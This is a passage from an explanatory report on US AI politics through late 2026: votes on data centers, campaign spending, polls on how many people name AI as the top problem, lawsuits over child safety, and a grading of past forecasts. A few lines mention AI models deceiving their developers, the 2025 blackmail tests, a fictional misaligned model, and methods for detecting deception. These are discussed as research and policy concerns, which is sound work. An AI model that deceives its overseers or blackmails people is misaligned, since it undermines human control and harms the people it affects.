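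A hypothetical example shows how tight this limit is. Suppose American companies are six months ahead and slow to two thirds of their usual speed, while Chinese companies don't slow down at all. The Americans lose one month of their lead every three months, so it is gone after 18 months. By then they have postponed dangerous AI by only six months. To get the extra year or two that Amodei wanted, they would need a longer lead or an agreement with China. (Chinese companies learn partly from American models, so they might slow down somewhat too, and the lead would last longer.)

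So the objection is a good one against a long slowdown by the United States alone, but not against a six-week delay. It is also a reason to negotiate with China, and here the administration did more than its talk of a conspiracy suggests. In September, Trump hosted a Chinese state visit at which the White House took steps to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. Amodei welcomed this. A hotline is much less than an agreement on the pace of AI, but such an agreement would need this kind of contact.

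In 2024, OpenAI and Google had fought California's SB 1047, and Anthropic had given it only lukewarm support. By late 2026, leaders of all three companies wanted to slow AI development, but the federal government would not require it. The reversal was least complete at OpenAI. Brockman, who signed the accord for the company, had also helped finance the campaign fund against strict regulation. The administration had been willing to use force against Anthropic in June, but it declined to bind itself and the companies to a law that set out when it could do so again.

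## Voters turn to data centers, jobs and child safety, 2026

By the fall of 2026, most Americans told pollsters that AI was developing too quickly. Congress had not acted, and the companies had signed only a nonbinding accord. On November 3, voters in dozens of American communities decided directly whether to allow data centers, the buildings full of computers on which companies train and run their models.

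### Forty-one votes on data centers

The data center industry lost 40 of the 41 local ballot measures that CNBC counted in 10 states, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) gives 13 states, probably from a list that covers the whole year. Ohio had 21 measures and Illinois had 7. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) reports that four Ohio communities banned data centers using more than 25 megawatts, while five others, including Granville, Urbana and Piqua, approved outright bans. Several of the Ohio measures won more than 70% of the vote.

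A limit of 25 megawatts rules out any data center useful for training a frontier model. Ballotpedia (2026) reports that one campus planned in Wisconsin for OpenAI and Oracle would need an estimated 3,500 megawatts, 140 times that limit.

Other measures were milder, and some in Illinois were only advisory. In Janesville, Wisconsin, voters gave themselves a veto over any project costing more than $450 million on a former General Motors site, where a developer had proposed an $8 billion data center campus. The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra reviews for industrial developments.

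Opponents of data centers talked about water, noise, land and the strain on local grids. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) adds electricity costs and local control, and *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) adds pollution. Losing control of AI was not among the main complaints.

Opponents' wins in 40 of 41 votes overstate how unpopular data centers are, because measures tend to reach the ballot in places where opponents are already organized. But polls also show opposition. Trapnell cites an October survey in which 71% of Ohioans favored a temporary ban on new construction, and EconoTimes reported that 72% of respondents in another poll opposed an AI data center in their own community. Residents also sacrifice little by voting no. Their town gives up tax revenue and some jobs, but they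 can still use ChatGPT.

### From utility bills to governors' races

Mahoney points out that Black environmental organizers fought data centers for years before the subject became national news. In September 2025, 44% of Americans said they would welcome a data center nearby, according to Fortune (2025). That November, Democrats took two seats on Georgia's Public Service Commission, which regulates utilities, after campaigns about rising electricity bills, but no exit poll asked voters whether data centers influenced them. Republicans such as Senator Josh Hawley were also worried about electricity rates.

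In 2026, lawmakers in at least 25 states introduced bills to repeal or restrict subsidies for data centers, and eight states passed such bills, according to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities. Only Maine repealed all of its subsidies. In Mason, Michigan, critics who thought a data center ordinance was too weak collected 700 signatures against it, which persuaded the city council to repeal it without a public vote, according to Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026*.

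By November, data centers had become an issue in statewide campaigns. Ruddock lists three newly elected governors, in Texas, Georgia and Maine, who had called for a pause in construction or openly wanted one. Georgia's Democrats won a third seat on the utility commission, which gave them their first majority since 1996. Abdul El-Sayed, Michigan's new senator, presented data centers as part of the high cost of living. Sherrod Brown, who won Ohio's Senate race, called his opponent "the face of data centers".

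Ruddock concedes that one issue rarely decides a statewide race, and these winners were also Democrats in a good year for their party. The local measures are much clearer evidence because voters were deciding only a single issue.

### What $79 million bought

Two networks of political committees fought over AI regulation in the midterms. Leading the Future, backed by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wanted light rules and a national law that would override state laws. Public First, with significant backing from Anthropic, wanted stronger safeguards. AI committees spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) gives a figure of $250 million for the AI and cryptocurrency industries together, but most of that is cryptocurrency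 money.

The biggest fight was over Alex Bores, who had sponsored New York's RAISE Act and was running in a Democratic primary for the House. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. He finished second in June. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, gives a slightly lower total of $21.3 million, which would be 42% of what the two networks spent on primaries.

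The result was not a clear victory for either side. Leading the Future defeated the candidate it had targeted, which may discourage other legislators from writing similar laws. But the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. Public First outspent Leading the Future by nearly two to one and still lost, which complicates the argument by some safety advocates that the industry's money explains their political defeats.

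After that the committees became cautious. Sledge found in late October that only 5% of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election. Leading the Future put most of its general election money into safe seats, where a donor can earn a politician's gratitude with little risk of embarrassment. The most it spent on a close race was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". Sam Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

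These losses don't prove that voters punished candidates for taking AI money. In the closest races, most Republicans backed by either network lost, including those backed by the network that wanted stricter rules. That looks more like a bad year for Republicans than a reaction to AI. The Ohio result is also less clear than it seems, because the cryptocurrency industry spent $64 million trying to stop Brown and would have lost that race even if nobody had mentioned data centers.

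### How many people call AI the country's main problem

When people mention AI in answer to Gallup's open-ended question about the country's most important problem, Gallup files it under "advancement of computers/technology". In October and November 2023, when Washington and London were announcing their first measures on frontier AI, Gallup (2024) recorded no such answers at all. There has been only a slight change since:

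| Months | Share naming computers or technology |
|---|---|
| September 2023 to February 2024 | None, or under 0.5% |
| March and April 2024 | 1% |
| May 2024 to January 2025 | None, or under 0.5% |
| December 2025 | 1% |
| January to March 2026 | Under 0.5% |
| April 2026 | 1% |
| May to July 2026 | Under 0.5% |
| August to October 2026 | 1% |

In October 2026, 26% of respondents named the government as the most important problem and 17% named inflation, according to Gallup's *Most Important Problem*. The three months in a row at 1% are the longest run at that level in the table, and they followed the Hugging Face attack in July. But in a sample of about 1,200 people, 1% is around 12 people and under 0.5% is fewer than 6, so a few answers could account for the rise.

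Gallup probably counts some worries about AI under other categories. A person who fears losing a job to AI might say "unemployment", and one whose electricity bill has gone up might say "inflation". The unemployment category can't include many of these worries, since only 1% to 3% of people named it each month from January to July 2026. The inflation category could include more. Gallup accepts several answers from each person, so people could have named AI as a second or third problem, but hardly anyone did.

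A separate Gallup survey before the election found that voters' top priorities were the economy, health care and the war with Iran (Saad, 2026, *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*). Although 73% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned in September that AI could threaten human survival, only about 1% named AI when asked what was wrong with the country.

The ballot measures show how an issue can win by large margins despite such low salience. Voters choosing a candidate have to weigh AI against health care, prices and everything else the candidate stands for, and AI usually matters less to them. On a local measure they vote on a single issue, and their support directly becomes a binding rule. That almost never happens with frontier models, because no state or town has put regulation of them to a vote.

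AI may still become a bigger issue for voters. In *What percentage of Americans will consider AI or advancement of computers/technology*, a question on the forecasting website Metaculus, 96 forecasters estimated that 11.7% of Americans would name AI or technology in January 2028. Immigration, which politicians do pay attention to, was named by about the same share in July 2026.

### Protests and hunger strikes

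Few people have protested specifically against extinction risk. A handful attended the campaign group PauseAI's first demonstration, held in Brussels in May 2023. In June 2025 about 60 people gathered outside Google DeepMind's London office to accuse Google of breaking promises it made at the Seoul summit. In February 2026 a few hundred people marched past AI companies' offices in London, together with groups that had other complaints about AI. The next month about 200 people walked between the San Francisco offices of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI.

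In September 2025, Guido Reichstadter began a 30-day hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters, demanding that the company end its race to build more powerful AI. Two other men held shorter hunger strikes outside Google DeepMind in London. One of them, Michael Trazzi, asked Demis Hassabis to say that DeepMind would stop developing frontier models if its competitors did. A year later Hassabis endorsed Amodei's call for a slowdown, though there is no sign that the hunger strike influenced him.

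These protests drew far fewer people than campaigns over data centers. In one small town where roughly 3,200 people had voted in the last election for governor, a campaign to put a data center question on the ballot filed 1,529 signatures. Signing a petition takes much less effort than marching, let alone fasting, but the campaign still collected more signatures than the San Francisco march drew participants from a metropolitan area of several million.

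### Children, courts and classrooms

AI companies have been sued more often over harm to children than over any catastrophic risk. In August 2025, 44 state attorneys general warned AI companies that they would answer for knowingly harming children. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states sued on October 14, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). The states allege that OpenAI falsely presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children. They also allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions and in some cases assisted suicide or failed to discourage it. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections".

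Legislators also moved quickly. California's SB 243, which Governor Newsom signed in October 2025, covers companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or romance. Companies must have a procedure for responding to users who mention suicide. At least every three hours, they must also remind users they know are minors that they are talking to a machine. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. Only the attorney general can seek a fine under SB 53, the frontier AI law Newsom had signed two weeks earlier. A parent can therefore enforce the chatbot law more directly than anyone outside government can enforce the law on catastrophic risk. The day he signed SB 243, Newsom vetoed a stricter bill that would have kept many companion chatbots away from children altogether.

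Schools have gone further than legislatures. Education Week's *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?* (2026) reports that the country's two largest districts banned students from using generative AI in September 2026, New York City in elementary and middle schools and Los Angeles for all students. These rules don't govern how companies train their models, but they show that public bodies will refuse a popular AI product when they think the harm outweighs the benefit.

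Fear for jobs has spread, but it has not led to anything as concrete. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reported that the share of workers who worry that technology could make their job obsolete rose from 20% to 27% in a year. Voters can't decide on automation in a local referendum, so the pressure comes through unions. The Teamsters, who represent truck drivers, persuaded California's legislature to pass bills in 2023 and 2024 requiring a human in heavy self-driving trucks, but Governor Newsom vetoed both.

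### Can this coalition slow AI?

The strongest opposition to AI companies formed around issues such as electricity bills and homework, which safety researchers had rarely made central to their case. They had spent years on deception, loss of control and tests for dangerous abilities. The November results fit the British trial in which environmental damage motivated people more than any other harm from AI.

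Some advocates see opposition to data centers as an opportunity. Frontier models need enormous computing power, so anyone who can block data centers can affect how fast AI advances, whatever their reasons. If the leading companies' computing power would otherwise grow fourfold each year, and state moratoriums cut this to threefold, a hundredfold increase would take 4.2 years instead of 3.3, a delay of about ten months. That is far more than the two to three days the AI Futures Project expected from Anthropic's delayed training run, and close to the extra year Amodei wanted.

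Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez tried to unite opponents of data centers and AI safety advocates in March 2026 with a bill to halt new AI data centers nationwide until Congress had passed protections for safety, workers and the environment. The halt that opponents wanted would also give Congress a reason to write the rules that safety advocates wanted. Politicians who have won elections by attacking AI companies also have less to fear from voting for audits or a power to block models.

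The growth rates in that example are invented, and the real effect of local bans is probably much smaller. If one Ohio town turns a company away, the company can try the next county, Texas or the Persian Gulf. It can also use its existing computers more efficiently. Forty local votes will hardly change national growth in computing power, but a long moratorium in Texas or Georgia might slow it. Pushing data centers abroad could make matters worse if the host government were less interested in inspecting them.

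The other view is that the coalition wants things that companies can provide without making AI safer. Microsoft promised in January 2026 to pay enough for electricity that its data centers would not raise residents' bills, and to replace more water than it used. Anthropic made a similar promise about electricity in February. A company could keep both promises, check its users' ages and prevent its chatbots from discussing suicide with teenagers, and still build a system that escapes its control. On this view, the opposition would disappear if the data centers' neighbors were satisfied. The votes in November suggest that they are not satisfied so far, and distrust of the companies may make such promises less effective than this argument assumes.

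Dean Ball had warned safety advocates in 2024 that a broad alliance would turn them into a movement against AI in general. A more immediate danger for them is that public pressure, which saved all state AI laws in 2025, could next save only those on child safety and data centers. In his December 2025 order against state AI laws, Trump asked his advisers to propose a federal law that would override such laws but spare state rules on child safety and most of those on data centers. Fears for children had helped defeat the ten-year ban on state AI laws, so a new proposal that protected children would give senators like Marsha Blackburn less reason to object, even if it eliminated SB 53 and the RAISE Act.

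Attention to familiar harms has not yet prevented laws on catastrophic risk. California passed SB 53, on catastrophic risk, and SB 243, on companion chatbots, in the same session. Experiments by Hoes and Gilardi found no sign that worrying about catastrophe makes people care less about immediate harms, though they did not test the reverse. But the two kinds of concern have mostly produced separate rules. None of the data center bans requires anyone to examine a model, and SB 243's requirement that chatbots remind users every three hours that they are machines would not protect against a model that deceives its developers.

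Safety advocates would gain most from measures that also meet a popular demand. The lawsuits against OpenAI may be an example, since courts can make a company hand over internal documents about what it knew before releasing a model. A state considering a pause on data centers could likewise permit them only if outside auditors examine the models trained there. Voters concerned about electricity prices would have little reason to object, but someone would have to get the audit requirement into the legislation.

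## Forecasts of the political response, checked against events

Most of what safety researchers expected from voters and governments is too vague to check. In November 2023 Matthew Barnett told a critic that he would rather offer a precise forecast, even a flawed one, than only vague ones. A few other people have given dates, probabilities or detailed stories. Some of their forecasts had come due by December 2026, and for most of the rest we can at least see which way events are moving.

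### A 2021 story about 2026

Daniel Kokotajlo published "What 2026 Looks Like" in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. It tells a year-by-year story of AI, and much of it was accurate, including its description of chatbots and AI assistants. Its political forecasts were less accurate. In the story, AI propaganda grows enormously from 2024 on, along with AI censorship, and by 2026 liberals and conservatives in the West use entirely separate technology.

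In 2021, many technology companies leaned left and moderated political speech accordingly. Kokotajlo had assumed that they would automate this moderation and that conservatives would leave to build their own internet. Instead, the companies moderated less and some of them backed Trump. Elon Musk bought Twitter, but plenty of leftists stayed on it. Kokotajlo told Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, that he had "basically missed this".

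Kokotajlo also thought that the propaganda might be as widespread as he had feared without anybody noticing, because people who run large numbers of fake accounts don't publish their results. That can't be ruled out, but the same explanation doesn't work for the claim about separate internets, which everyone would have noticed.

He did better in predicting a fight between the United States and China over chips, though he put it in 2024 and the American export limits came in October 2022. He also expected safety researchers to build artificial situations in which an AI could gain by treachery, and people to argue about the confusing results, much as they did after the blackmail tests of 2025. But most of the story's political claims are about how AI would affect politics, and only the chip fight is about what governments would do about AI.

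### Barnett's odds and his critics' odds

Barnett gave a 60 to 90% chance that the United States would adopt sensible rules before 2035 for uncovering deception in the most powerful models. He put the chance at 75 to 94% if AI powerful enough to transform the economy arrived before then. He listed some methods the rules might require. Developers could test the model in a simulation, have a separate "lie detector" model judge its answers, or search its internal workings for hidden motives. They could alter its weights, which Barnett compared to getting it drunk, and then question it. They could also make many slightly different copies, hoping that an honest one would expose the others.

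Three years later, no federal law requires any of this. California's SB 53 makes developers report only some of the deception they happen to find. Trump's order of June 2026 set up voluntary tests for cyberattacks.

The forecast has eight years left. Its result may depend on who decides what is "sensible" and on whether a state law counts as one adopted in the United States. A yes would not settle the argument that led to the forecast, since one critic bet on yes while expecting that detecting and fixing deception would still be mostly unsolved in 2035.

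The same critic offered some rough forecasts in return, all assuming that transformative AI had not arrived by the forecast date. One was a 75% chance that fewer than 10% of Americans would consider AI the most important problem in January 2028. Gallup's figure was 1% in October 2026, so this forecast looks fairly likely to be correct.

Another forecast was a 35% chance that, if a Republican won the presidency in 2024, American AI rules would be generally less strict by January 2028 than when the previous president left office. Trump won, but it is unclear whether the rules will end up less strict. Written federal rules are weaker, because Trump revoked Biden's reporting requirement and Congress has not replaced it. But Trump's Commerce Department removed a model from public use in June, which Biden never did. If state laws count, California has also adopted one since Biden left office.

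Barnett was not very interested in forecasting public opinion. He pointed out that regulation could be strict, broad and well made even if few Americans called AI their main concern. The events of June 2026 confirmed his point about strictness.

A different commenter gave about a 40% chance that, by late 2025, respected safety researchers from different camps would clearly call Biden's order largely unhelpful or disappointing. The commenter thought the order might serve as cover for accelerating AI. Trump revoked the order before most of its effects could appear, so the forecast can't be graded fairly.

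### Is AI a bigger issue than abortion?

In 2023 Scott Alexander gave a 20% chance that AI would be at least as big a political issue as abortion by 2028. Whether AI meets that standard depends on which poll is used.

Alexander later saw a survey in which AI ranked above abortion and climate change, and wrote that if the survey was to be taken seriously, his forecast had already failed. A commenter quoted on *In 2028, will AI be at least as big a political issue*, a page on the play-money prediction market Manifold, disagreed, arguing that people might choose AI from a list because it sounds important. The commenter guessed that if people were asked to name an issue themselves, about 1% would say AI, 5% climate change and 10% abortion.

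Gallup asks people to name an issue themselves, so we can check:

| 2026 | Computers or technology | Abortion | Technology at least as high? |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Under 0.5% | 1% | No |
| April | 1% | Under 0.5% | Yes |
| May | Under 0.5% | 1% | No |
| June | Under 0.5% | 1% | No |
| July | Under 0.5% | 1% | No |
| August | 1% | 1% | Yes |
| September | 1% | 1% | Yes |

The commenter's figure for AI was right, but the one for abortion was about ten times too high. In some months as many people name AI as abortion, because hardly anyone names either.

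Now suppose that somebody had to settle the forecast using these seven months. If the question is whether AI was "at least as big" in the latest month, the answer is yes. If AI has to be bigger, the answer is no, because September was a tie. An average over all seven months also gives no. Counting "under 0.5%" as 0.25%, technology averages 0.57% and abortion 0.89%. Alexander's survey, which apparently offered a list, gives yes. (Both Gallup figures are also rounded, so a tie at 1% could hide a lead for either.)

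One common way to score a forecast is to square the gap between the probability and the result, where 1 means that the event happened and 0 that it didn't:

- If the answer is yes, Alexander scores (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64.
- If the answer is no, he scores (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04.

Lower scores are better, and someone who says 50% to everything always scores 0.25. The same forecast therefore scores either much worse or much better than that, depending on which poll we use and how we treat ties. Traders in a related market are betting on whether AI will rank at least as high as abortion in Gallup's poll in 2028. One copy of a list on Manifold showed the chance at 60%, and another showed it at 51%. The market could resolve yes just because concern about abortion had faded.

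### How many people would name AI

AI Digest's *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* (2025) provides the best numerical evidence, from a survey of 421 people that was open from November 30, 2024, to January 20, 2025. Nearly three quarters said they had some professional or academic experience in AI, though mostly five years or less. About three quarters gave more than a 10% chance that AI able to do every job better and more cheaply than people would lead to something as bad as human extinction. Their views were therefore much closer to those of safety researchers than to those of the general public.

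Survey respondents forecast what share of Americans would name computers or technology as the country's most important problem at the end of 2025. The median forecast was 2%, but the result was about 0.625%, up from about 0.4% a year earlier, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. Some respondents who forecast more than 5% had expected job losses and safety fears to make AI a much bigger public issue.

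The odd precision of 0.625% seems to come from the way the organizers handled small numbers. Gallup prints an asterisk for anything under 0.5%. If we average one month at 1% with three asterisks and count each asterisk as 0.5%, we get

(1 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5) ÷ 4 = 0.625%.

Counting each asterisk as zero would give 0.25%. The forecasts were thus too high by a factor of between three and eight. Under the rules of Manifold's *What % of Americans will identify computers/technology advancement*, if Gallup added a category for AI, the organizers would add the two figures, or take the larger one if the same people might be in both.

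The same respondents expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annual revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. People who worried about AI had overestimated how much voters would care and underestimated how much money the companies would make, and both errors made regulation look easier than it was.

AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that three of the project's staff, including Kokotajlo, did particularly well on the salience question because they expected a slower rise. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher, came third in the survey overall. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, she gave a median forecast of 2% for December 2026. Gallup's figure was 1% in October, so her forecast may again be slightly high.

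Forecasts for 2028 are much higher. Metaculus's estimate for January 2028 is 11.7%, from 96 forecasters. A copy of the question with 136 forecasters, and so probably a later one, shows 19.3%. To get from 1% in October 2026 to 11.7% fifteen months later, the share naming AI would have to double about every four months, and to reach 19.3% it would have to double every three and a half. Gallup's figures on AI have not grown that fast so far. But a crisis can cause a rise that fast, as when the share of Americans naming the coronavirus went from 13% in March 2020 to 45% in April.

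AI Digest's survey for 2026 also asked about attitudes to AI, based on YouGov's polls on whether its effects on society are good or bad. Net sentiment is the share who expect more benefits than drawbacks minus the share who expect the reverse. In an undated snapshot, traders on Manifold's *What will be the net sentiment on AI benefits vs drawbacks* put the chance of a negative result at about 86%. The last such poll of the year will decide the question.

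### A government project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the 165-page essay *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. He expected AGI by about 2027 and some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He found it absurd to think the United States would let a startup develop superintelligence. He thought the mood in Washington would turn somber around 2026 or 2027, and officials would start asking whether they needed a new Manhattan Project. He thought the companies might join more or less willingly, much as defense contractors work for the Pentagon.

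The somber mood Aschenbrenner forecast arrived roughly on time, at least at the Treasury and in parts of Congress, but the government AGI project has not happened. In November 2025 Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a program to speed up science with AI, in an executive order that compared it to the Manhattan Project. The program uses AI for research at national laboratories and leaves building AGI to the companies, so it fits the forecast only on a generous reading. The accord that Trump had the companies sign in September 2026 is also evidence against the forecast, because Trump told them to police themselves.

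Aschenbrenner's reasoning has held up less well than the date he forecast. He wanted the government to lock down model weights and research secrets because he thought whoever held them would have a lasting advantage, and he expected open models to fall behind. In December 2026 Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that the best downloadable model, a Chinese one, was about three months behind the best public American models. If a rival can download something nearly as good a few months later, the government gains less from taking over a laboratory than Aschenbrenner supposed. Others reply that the gap is still wide enough to keep the United States and China racing.

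### The politics in *AI 2027*

In April 2025 Kokotajlo, Alexander and three co-authors published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI companies automate their own research and reach superintelligence within about three years. It includes more politics than Kokotajlo's 2021 story. In the scenario, the Pentagon begins hiring the leading company, the fictional OpenBrain, in 2026 for work on cyberattacks and data analysis. Late that year 10,000 people march against AI in Washington. By the middle of 2027 AI is deeply unpopular, and in October, after a leak about a misaligned model, 20% of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem.

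The Pentagon contracts came earlier than forecast. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) notes that Anthropic signed one worth $200 million in July 2025. AI also became unpopular earlier than forecast, judging by a September 2026 AP-NORC poll in which 64% said it was developing too quickly. The predicted march is late. The largest known AI marches of early 2026, in London and San Francisco, drew a few hundred people.

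The predicted date of the march could fairly be moved back, because the march in the story follows job losses and the AI causing those losses has taken longer to arrive. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) estimated that progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that pace, the march, which comes 19 months into the story, would happen after about 29 months (19 ÷ 0.65), around September 2027. The 20% figure would be due in early 2029. AI progress has sped up since that estimate, so dates adjusted for capability would now be somewhat earlier.

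That grading barely covers politics. Its numbers cover benchmarks, revenue, company valuations, computing power and how much AI speeds up research. In the passages it reviews line by line, the government appears mainly when OpenBrain assures officials that its model will refuse malicious requests. The comment on that passage discusses whether models can help with hacking and bioweapons, but not the assurance.

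FutureSearch, a forecasting company, compares an episode in the scenario, in which officials push "AI safety sympathizers" out of the leading laboratory in May 2027, with the Pentagon's decision in February 2026 to label all of Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The comparison is loose, because officials in the story fear whistleblowers, while the real dispute was over what the military could do with Claude. FutureSearch also mentions that a judge blocked the label, but an appeals court has since upheld a parallel one, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). FutureSearch admits that it can't measure how many details of a story were right, or how close they came.

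It also made its own predictions in April 2026, without probabilities. One was that the government would become more involved and safety more politicized, which happened in about two months. Another was that the public would learn of the most dangerous AI abilities through leaks, but so far companies have announced many of them themselves.

An independent tracker grades 53 of the scenario's predictions. It counts 27 as confirmed, ahead of schedule or on track, 4 as behind, 13 as "emerging" and 9 as too early to test. Its author thinks that the predictions on safety, security and governance are running ahead of those on raw ability. But the main example is an AI model, Claude Mythos Preview, finding thousands of software flaws, which is not a political response.

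Even that example's timing depends on who grades it. The tracker matches it to a model in the scenario's early 2027, which puts reality about a year ahead of the scenario. FutureSearch matches it to a passage about an earlier model, set in late 2025, which puts reality a few months behind it.

### Two forecasts about the midterms

Forecasters outside the safety field predicted the politics of the 2026 elections reasonably well. The State of AI Report, a yearly review by technology investors, had predicted that opposition to data centers would sweep the United States and sway some midterm or governors' races. Its 2026 edition graded this prediction as partly right because the November results were not yet known. In Georgia, candidates for governor and attorney general had already faced debate questions about their connections to data center projects.

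The results support the forecast less than one might expect. The local votes against data centers were not elections for office, and nobody has shown that the issue decided any of the governor's races that critics of data centers won.

Transformer's *Nine AI predictions for 2026* forecast that Leading the Future, the industry's campaign network, would have some wins but do less well than it hoped. That happened, though the forecast was easy to meet because the group had hoped for so much influence over Congress. The article gave three reasons: unlike the cryptocurrency industry's network, Leading the Future would face a rival group funded by safety advocates, have to defend unpopular positions, and get a lot of press attention. The first reason does not fit the results neatly, since the rival group spent almost twice as much in the most expensive fight, over Alex Bores, and lost.

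### The grades in December 2026

| Author | Date | Claim | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 2021 | AI propaganda and censorship split the internet by ideology by 2026 | Largely absent, by his own account | Wrong |
| Kokotajlo | 2021 | The US and China fight over chips in 2024 | US export limits in October 2022 | Right, but two years late |
| Alexander | 2023 | 20% chance that AI is at least as big an issue as abortion by 2028 | Level in some Gallup months, behind in others | Depends on wording |
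| Barnett | 2023 | 60 to 90% chance that the US requires sensible tests for deception before 2035 | Reporting rules only | Open |
| Critic of Barnett | 2023 | 75% chance that under 10% name AI as the top problem in January 2028 | 1% in October 2026 | Open, on course |
| Critic of Barnett | 2023 | 35% chance of looser AI rules by January 2028 under a Republican president | Fewer federal rules, more force | Open, depends on wording |
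| Aschenbrenner | 2024 | Government AGI project by 2027 or 2028 | Early access to models, no project | Open |
| AI Digest respondents | 2024–25 | 2% name technology as the top problem at the end of 2025 | About 0.6% | Too high |
| *AI 2027* | 2025 | Pentagon hires the leading AI company in 2026 | Contract with Anthropic in July 2025 | Right, but came early |
| *AI 2027* | 2025 | 10,000 people march in Washington in late 2026 | Known marches of a few hundred, elsewhere | Wrong so far |
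| *AI 2027* | 2025 | 20% name AI as the top problem in October 2027 | 1% in October 2026 | Open, far behind |
| State of AI Report | 2025 | Opposition to data centers sways some 2026 races | Local bans, with unclear effects on candidates | Partly right |
| Transformer | For 2026 | Industry's campaign network falls short of its hopes | One major win, then several losses | Right, but easy |

The Commerce Department's order of June 12 was probably the most forceful action any government took on AI in these years, but it matches none of the claims in the table. Aschenbrenner came closest, because he expected national security officials to stop treating AI companies as ordinary businesses.

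### Too few numbers, and forecasters with a stake

Thirteen forecasts are too few to show whether safety researchers predict politics well, especially since five are still open and the verdict on a sixth depends on wording. The selection is also unusual because it favors people who wrote down checkable claims and mostly omits those who said only that governments would never act.

Surveys of specialists could have filled the gap, but they tended to ask what people wanted. In late 2022 Rethink Priorities asked 107 people who knew about AI governance how they would feel about funding for each of 53 possible goals. The next year Jonas Schuett and colleagues asked 51 experts what AGI laboratories ought to do, and 98% wanted outside audits of models. Neither California's law nor New York's requires such audits, but that isn't a failed forecast, because the experts weren't predicting what governments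 would require.

Kokotajlo told Collier that he was never confident in every part of his 2021 scenario, and that a complete story is much less likely to come true than a few specific claims. Ten independent claims that are each 80% likely have only about an 11% chance of all being right (0.8¹⁰). Marking a whole scenario wrong because one event didn't happen is therefore too harsh, but giving it credit for the events that did happen is fair only if the misses are counted too.

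Several graders had also helped make the forecasts. The AI Futures Project graded its own scenario, and FutureSearch had contributed to the scenario's forecast of when AI would outdo the best programmers. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project decided how the questions in AI Digest's survey resolved, and kept his own name off the leaderboard for that reason. The self-grading has not been especially flattering so far, since Kokotajlo and Alexander both acknowledged their misses without being asked.

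A harder problem is that many of the forecasters wanted to change the outcome. Aschenbrenner predicted a government project and also argued for one. Kokotajlo and his co-authors published *AI 2027* partly so that people would prevent its worse ending. Vice President JD Vance said in May 2025 that he had read it, and in September 2026 he was urging caution about AI. Nobody can say whether reading it led to his caution. If it did, the scenario's success as a warning would make it less accurate as a forecast, which is the confusion Stefan Schubert described in 2016.
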